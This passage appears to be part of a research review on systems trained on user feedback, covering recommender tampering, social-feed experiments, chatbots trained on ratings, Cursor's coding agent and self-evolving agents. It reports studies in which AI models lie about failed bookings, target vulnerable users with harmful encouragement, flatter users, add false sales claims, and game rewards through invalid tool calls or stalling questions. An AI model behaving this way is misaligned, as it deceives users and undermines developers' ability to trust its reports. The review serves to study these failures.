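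Ordinary training almost never produced cooperation. Adding population-based training, without changing the reward, often led agents to cooperate when the populations were large. This method for tuning a learner's settings trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with duplicates of the best. A copy that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the method keeps the cooperators, even though each copy optimizes only its current reward.

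A simple form of Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, failed the same test without any population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last choice, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. Developers therefore cannot make an agent short-sighted just by setting its algorithm to ignore future rewards.

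Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often when the top article suited them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The method caused extra change only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a less accurate early version might pass a safety test that a more accurate one would fail. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation to allow such change, so their finding is about how much the training method increased it.

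They tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that works to change its users then leaves before it can benefit. This reduced cooperation in the small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training but did not work well on the simulated news site.

Companies select in a similar way when they run several versions of a feed for some weeks and keep the one that people use most. Krueger and colleagues' reasoning applies to such trials, although they did not study them. A version that happened to make people use the feed more out of habit would tend to be kept, even if no version was updated during the trial.

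### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues applied to reward tampering. In their diagram, a recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which affect later clicks and so the reward. They call it user tampering when a recommender exploits this path to increase long-term engagement.

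The remedies for reward tampering mostly fail here because the reward function stays intact. A click counts the same before and after the user's opinions change. One remedy that might still work is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a saved model of the user's preferences. This would protect users from manipulation, but it would also ignore changes they made themselves. If a user became interested in politics independently, the system would go on showing little of it.

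Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea with five simulated users and a recommender that offered each user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. One left-wing user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75%. The researchers took this effect from studies of real social media users, in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarisation.

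Tampering could increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from this user on average. If showing ten right-wing articles first were enough to raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to 75%, those ten would get about one click and the remaining 20 left-wing articles would get 15, for a total of about 16.

The recommender, trained by Q-learning, found a strategy of this kind. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested what the user liked. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side in the second quarter and mostly articles from the user's own side in the second half. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users but not with the centrist, because nothing it showed would have changed that user's clicks. A simple rule that recommended at random for ten articles and then kept to the most successful source earned a similar reward.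 The tampering therefore gained little, but it kept appearing in repeated training runs.

The recommender followed the same pattern with users who were not part of its training. By then its policy no longer changed, but it still responded to each user's clicks.

The simulation gave the recommender only three sources, and its designers made tampering possible. They also used a basic form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Large commercial systems use deep neural networks, which offer no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless policy instead.

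### Penalising changes outside a safe range

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers predict how a recommender will change its users before releasing it. The method trains a neural network on logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network infers each user's preferences and simulates how those preferences would change under a new recommender.

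Developers then need to decide which changes are acceptable. Because listing every harmful change is hard, Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" and penalise the recommender for moving people away from them. For example, they compare a user's preferences with those the user had at the start, or with those the user would develop if recommendations were random, which they treat as a rough substitute for natural change.

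The penalty depends on how much a user would have valued the items they chose under the new recommender if they had the reference preferences. Suppose a recommender turns a casual football fan into someone who watches betting programmes every night. Engagement is high, but the programmes score low under the reference preferences because the person who joined the site would have had little interest in them.

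The team tested this on simulated users. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender moved most users' preferences towards the same small region, where their choices were easier to predict. The short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty kept users much closer to the reference preferences, but it reduced engagement by 30%, to below the short-sighted recommender's level. A company that earns money from engagement would therefore have a reason not to use the penalty.

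The penalised recommender trained on the sum of the three scores, so its high values in the last two columns show that the training worked, not that anyone was better off. Its total score was almost as high when it trained only on the learned model of users (15.52) as when it trained on the true simulated users (16.05). Developers might therefore be able to find and reduce this kind of influence without experimenting on real people. But the method assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, and its designers built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain from changing people.

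### Changes that people welcome

A random feed is an odd standard for natural change. If someone joined a music site to learn to like jazz, a system that kept their tastes close to what random songs would produce would serve them badly. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts will penalise some harmless recommenders, and that nobody would want a system that tried to keep preferences static. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having no incentive to change people's preferences and having an incentive to preserve them. An incentive to preserve preferences could discourage a recommender from showing a good argument that might change someone's mind.

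Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that only the user can tell which changes to their preferences are welcome. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. People also care about how their preferences change, and may welcome a taste they acquired through study but resent the same taste if somebody else engineered it.

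Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could describe the likely effect of its recommendations and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who watched one musical from the 1970s could say it was an exception.

They admit that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences instead. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easy they would be to change. Asking for consent also requires predicting how a recommendation will affect someone, which Carroll and colleagues have done only for simulated users. Still, the proposal offers a way to learn whether a person is glad to have changed, which the other remedies lack.

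### What changed when people switched X's algorithm on

Field experiments directly measure how people respond to what they see, which the simulations have to assume. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran on the social network X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one and paid them to keep to it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

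About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, each compared with people who kept their existing feed. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
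| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching on had statistically significant effects on everything except which party people identified with and how hostile they felt towards the other party. It moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current news, which is a small change for one person but could matter across millions of users. Switching off had no statistically significant effects.

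On average, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and posts by political activists 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. The experiment did not test whether more conservative users were more profitable or easier to predict, so it is evidence that ranking influences opinion, but not that a learning system changed people's opinions because this increased its reward.

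Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and off to the accounts people followed. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. In the chronological feeds these people had, or would have had, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Longtime users who switched the algorithm off still followed the same accounts, so they continued to see much of the same material.

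The experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but these people may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure. The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on are based on about 1,200 people and seem to be concentrated among Republicans and independents.

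### Smaller effects on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

In an earlier experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

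This matches the result of switching the algorithm off on X. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal company documents, offered a similar explanation. She objected that thousands of users had joined very large groups before the experiment, and that posts from those groups would have filled their feeds (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, also cautions in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that the results apply only to the algorithms as they were in autumn 2020. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid the research costs and handled the individual data. A trial that started new Facebook users on one feed or the other would show whether early exposure has a lasting effect there too.

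In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations on a site they built to look like YouTube. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, everyone started with a video the researchers assigned and then chose up to four more. Some people got four recommendations split evenly between the two sides. For others, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched.

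The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but mostly did not change their opinions. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives' opinions moved by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those of moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. The fourth experiment showed some people increasingly extreme videos, and its results did not support the popular idea that such sequences radicalise most viewers.

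These experiments could have detected quite small changes, but they tested a weak treatment. Among people with strong views, the slanted recommendations shifted the political balance of the chosen videos by 6 to 12 percentage points. With four choices in a session, that is at most about half a video per person. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say their results cannot rule out effects from months of viewing. The opening video affected moderates' opinions, which suggests that content could persuade people when what they saw differed enough.

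A stronger change to the ranking can affect hostility too. The Decoder describes an experiment in *Science* that altered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. The researchers moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed, and this influenced how people felt about the opposing party. The researchers chose which posts to move, so this result again concerns the ranking and not how a system learned it.

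### Clicks compared with what people say they want

Good journalism also changes people's opinions, so a feed that does so is not necessarily misaligned. A clearer test is whether the feed shows people what they say they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that each of 806 users would have seen in the algorithmic feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

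The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own trials had found that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor proxy for whether people wanted to see political tweets.

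The researchers also simulated a feed made of the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common as before. Asking people what they want may therefore reduce hostility but increase their exposure to their own side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell and people's exposure to their own side did not increase. These simulated feeds drew on only about 20 tweets per user, whereas a real platform has far more civil posts to choose from.

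### What carries over to agents

The field studies compare algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, or one ranking with another. None compares a ranker that keeps learning from its users with a frozen copy of the same ranker. To do that, a platform would have to randomly assign people to a ranker that updates every night or to a copy frozen on the first day, then compare their opinions and satisfaction months later. The existing studies are evidence that these systems influence people, but they don't show that live learning causes the influence. A frozen ranker that promoted the same activists on X might have had the same effect.

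The evidence about feeds may also understate or overstate how much an assistant could shape its users. It may understate this because a feed selects from posts that other people wrote, while an assistant can write a message for one person and respond to their objections, or overstate it because a large platform can learn from millions of reactions to a single post, while an assistant may have only a few ratings from each user. An assistant can also ask users whether they welcome a change in their habits, as Ashton and Franklin propose, though it may have learned to ask in a way that gets a favourable answer.

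The finding about followed accounts probably applies more directly to agents, because agents also make changes that outlast them. The purchasing agent might set up standing orders, save a list of preferred suppliers and sign the manager up for those suppliers' newsletters. If the office later froze or replaced the agent, the manager would still receive the newsletters, and any new agent would start from the same list.

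## Assistants and sales agents trained on ratings, edits and purchases

Chatbots can learn from their users' ratings, as feeds learn from clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when its reward is the user's approval.

The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by other language models, which scored its replies. The highest-scoring conversations counted as a thumbs up and the lowest-scoring as a thumbs down. The chatbot was trained on both before the next round, much as a company might keep retraining a product on its customers' ratings.

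| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
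| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original chatbot behaved well in most of these conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

The booking task is closest to an agent's work. Users could not see the tool fail, and they tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or to request more details as though nothing had happened. Hindsight feedback would probably catch the false claim but might miss the question about the weather, since a user who decides not to travel never learns that the tool failed.

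### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, as few as 2% of whom rated harmful encouragement highly. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged harm in conversations with the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on the notes calling anyone gullible, because the chatbot could use other cues.

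An assistant can get higher ratings by giving each group of users the response it rewards. Suppose a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as −1, and that 98% of users reward sound advice and penalize encouragement, while 2% do the opposite. The rating averages 0.96 if everyone gets sound advice, −0.96 if everyone gets encouragement, and 1 if each group gets what it rewards. A company tracking average satisfaction would see it rise by only 0.04 when the assistant switched from sound advice for everyone to the response each group rewards. But in conversations with the 2%, the rating would rise from −1 to 1, which is a strong training signal.

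Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users give the ratings, their conversations contain a lot of information about them. This is an advantage of having strangers judge responses beforehand, even though they know less about what the user needs.

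The team also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the conversation.

### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little.

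The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

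Ordinary safety tests mostly failed to detect the harm. Training on users' ratings often left scores on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity unchanged. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful behavior, the chatbot scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples improved the test scores even in the therapy setting, where the examples did little to reduce the harm, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the chatbot had become much safer.

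The simulated users limit what this experiment can show. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because its users had a good experience whenever they chose the harmful option. The chatbot was also small, though harmful behaviour increased in the same way in larger Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues used real people, and found that training a model on annotators' feedback can teach it to mislead them about factual and coding questions.

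### What real users reward

A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), tested the assumption that some real users reward harmful replies. It analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. It used an automated classifier to find conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution or wrote every message for a user's romance.

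All three kinds of conversation received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the advice in a way that went against their values. These users often expressed regret. Some, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted and then felt that it did not sound like them. So users can penalise harm in their ratings once they recognise it, but those who have adopted a false belief usually don't know that it is false.

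Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The study was also observational, so it could not show how the same users would have rated a better reply. Nobody trained a model on these ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a frozen reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The share of chosen replies that were harmful changed little when there were more replies to choose from. In this test, the frozen model neither favoured harmful replies, as users' ratings seemed to, nor did much to screen them out.

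### Meta's trial with Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using Love reactions, the heart emojis that people can add to messages from Meta AI. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team chose this reaction partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week.

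They trained a reward model on a million past messages to predict which would get a heart. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with those versions' real heart rates. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

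| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

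The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye because goodbyes had accompanied hearts. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Per 100,000 messages, the version with the higher weight received about 28 more hearts and produced about 2,080 more replies containing a goodbye.

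The reward model was trained using real reactions and then frozen. Real hearts increased by 28%, so the model was at least partly right about what people would react to. If the extra goodbyes didn't earn hearts, newer data could have corrected that error. The model also tended to penalise appropriate refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, and it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Newer data would not have fixed these weaknesses if users kept reacting in the same way.

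The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which may make answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to sound warm raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when users stated what they believed.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI made a similar change to ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring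 the previous version on Monday.

The episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs data, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. OpenAI believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Meta's trial shows a similar effect under more controlled conditions, with helpfulness falling as the weight on hearts rose.

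Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The user trial could not provide an independent check because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to the reactions that the new reward had trained the model to produce.

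Earlier that week, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people later regret, but it may help less when someone stays happy with a false belief, as many users in Sharma and colleagues' data seemed to.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that some users who recognise that a chatbot is flattering them stop conversing with it and use it only for practical tasks. If they also stop rating conversations, a larger share of the remaining ratings will come from people who like the flattery.

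### Cursor's coding agent

Users have a better chance of noticing a bad answer in programming, because they can run the code. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor can update its Composer model every five hours. For each update, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from people's sessions, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline.

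This process improved Composer 1.5 in randomised comparisons with users. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The first two measures are also user reactions like those used in training, so they cannot show whether the code was better in ways that users missed.

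Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. It acts on a user's computer through tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

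In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The rate of editing would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

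### Do live users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including the way Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that a model is less likely to get away with cheating than in a simulation, where cheating just earns it a higher score. Real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

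They are probably right about the weakness of simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes detect an artificial environment and tries tricks there that it would not use in production. Training on live sessions removes this difference between training and use.

Cursor's own examples give weaker support to the idea that users expose the cheating. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded the example before that annoyance could affect training. Cursor discovered the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate. Users' complaints help only if developers record them and look for the cause, and in both cases somebody at Cursor had to examine how the company was collecting or scoring the data.

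The argument fails when an error pleases the user. Jackson and colleagues say that raising the reward leads to a better model "by definition" if the reward truly captures what users want, but whether it does is disputed. The false booking in Williams and colleagues' experiment earned a good rating because the user did not know the booking had failed. GPT-4o's flattery did well in a trial with real users. OpenAI recognised the problem within days of the full release, partly from user feedback, so a wider audience can reveal what a small trial misses. However, much of the flattery was obvious, whereas a chatbot that misled only 2% of its users might attract few complaints.

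Feedback on code has similar gaps. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an edit hides an error message without fixing the cause, the user may keep it for months, and training will count it as a success.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. But it is hard to tell from a single verdict on a long task which step went wrong. In its account of a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools. It then trains the model, for that step only, to act more as it would have with the hint. This works only for errors that developers have identified.

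### Sales that leave out the buyer

A reward can be accurate and still omit harm to other people. Advertisers, for example, want clicks, which a platform can count exactly. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to write advertisements. Its reward model learned from past advertisements that differed only in their text, and favoured the version that had drawn more clicks.

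In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, compared with a model that imitated good advertisements. Advertisers also created 18.5% more versions of their text, a sign that they liked its suggestions. The analysis focused on clicks, views and the number of advertisements, which don't measure whether the advertisements were accurate or whether the people who clicked were glad they did.

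El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for this kind of hidden harm in a simulation. They trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. Training reinforced the message that the majority preferred. In the version reported below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false claims.

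The gain is the number of percentage points above 50% at which audiences preferred the trained model's messages to the original model's.

| Task and model | Gain | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
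| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave the toll as at least 78. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama and from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen.

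El and Zou conclude that models become less aligned as they compete more successfully, but their figures do not show that deception caused the success. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from two different training methods. In the sales task, Llama made false claims in about three more pitches per thousand. Even if every one of those extra pitches had turned a lost sale into a win, they would explain only 0.3 points of its 5.9-point gain. Qwen's false claims rose by 40% in the same task, yet it gained almost nothing in sales. Some of the deception may therefore be a side effect of training models to sound persuasive.

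The result still matters for a company that trains on sales, because the company would not see the additional false claims in its sales figures. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitch, choosing it in 56% of 925 comparisons. They chose before any purchase, so a buyer who later discovered that the watch case was not silicone could not have affected the reward.

### Higher margins at German petrol stations

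Pricing software can impose costs on customers without deceiving anyone. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the software in a shorter article with the same main title. According to its developers, it sets prices and uses the resulting sales to set the next ones, with the aim of maximising profit. Many such programs use reinforcement learning, and most stations let them run without human intervention.

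The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. About 20% of stations showed at least two such shifts within four weeks, mostly in the summer of 2017. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers estimated the software's effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

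Adopting the software raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15%. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. (An earlier draft by Assad gave lower estimates, 9% overall and 28% in markets with two stations.) This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped each station understand its customers better, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

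Faster reactions could explain how this happens. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents and draws 600 litres of its rival's sales, it earns €128 a day until the rival responds. If the rival matches the cut within minutes, both sell 1,000 litres and earn €80. A program that learns from profits will learn that price cuts are unprofitable, without any agreement between the stations. Clark and Ershov report that where all stations had adopted pricing software, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

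They also stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. The software recorded prices, sales and profits accurately, and the stations got the profits they wanted. Drivers paid for the higher margins, but the software's objective did not include their losses. The researchers could not observe which program each station used or how much that program kept learning after installation. A fixed rule that immediately matched every price cut might have had the same effect, so the higher margins are not evidence that stopping the software from learning would have protected drivers.

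## Gradual change through memory and repeated updates

An agent with frozen weights can still learn from consequences by acting on notes about earlier results. A language model chooses each action based on the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take in at one time, and that text can include these notes.

### How a result changes the next choice

The purchasing agent, for example, learns from its notes to send a cheerful message before the satisfaction form. It first orders lamps, sends a cheerful message and gets a 9, then writes down the order, the message and the score. The following week it orders shelves without sending a message, gets a 6 and records that too. When someone asks for desks, the software searches the notes for similar orders and places both entries above the new request. The model now reads that the order with a message got the higher score, so it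 is more likely to send one.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent's response as y = π_θ([x; M(x)]), where x is the new request, M(x) is the set of notes retrieved for it and θ stands for the weights. The weights stay fixed, but M(x) changes with experience, so the same request can get different responses in March and May. Within a single long task, experience can change the agent's responses without a memory file, because its earlier attempts and their results are still in the context window.

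Reward hacking can arise in the same way, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. In a 2024 experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, a language model repeatedly rewrote its social media posts after seeing engagement figures. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. Wang and colleagues cite this kind of escalation as an example of an agent exploiting a feedback loop, since its earlier output becomes part of its input.

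Newer models have the same weakness. *COBALT* (2026) tested coding models on feedback from partly faulty test cases and found considerable in-context reward hacking even in the latest ones. Adding faulty feedback to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a planted way to find the hidden solution and a memory that carried over between games. Three of the five models cheated. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. A safety test that covered only the first game would have missed much of the cheating.

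### Misevolution by four routes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's efforts to improve itself cause unintended harm. They tested four parts of an agent that can change during use.

| Route | What changes | Safety result | With a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, trained on tasks the model sets itself | Safety fell in every model; one ended with 59.5% safe responses | 62.75% |
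| Memory | Strategies saved from earlier coding work | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Programs the agent writes and reuses | 65.5% of later, security-sensitive tasks handled unsafely | Not tested |
| Workflow | The sequence of steps for producing an answer | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory fix was an instruction to treat saved experiences as references, not rules. It helped, but no fix restored the agent's original level of safety.

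The workflow result shows that selecting for success on harmless tasks can produce unsafe behavior. A search program tried different arrangements of steps and kept those that did best on ordinary programming problems. The winning arrangement generated three answers and combined them. On harmful requests, the combining step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous. The tool result is less informative about learning, because it measures how often agents built a flawed tool or used a sound one carelessly, and neither behavior was trained through rewards.

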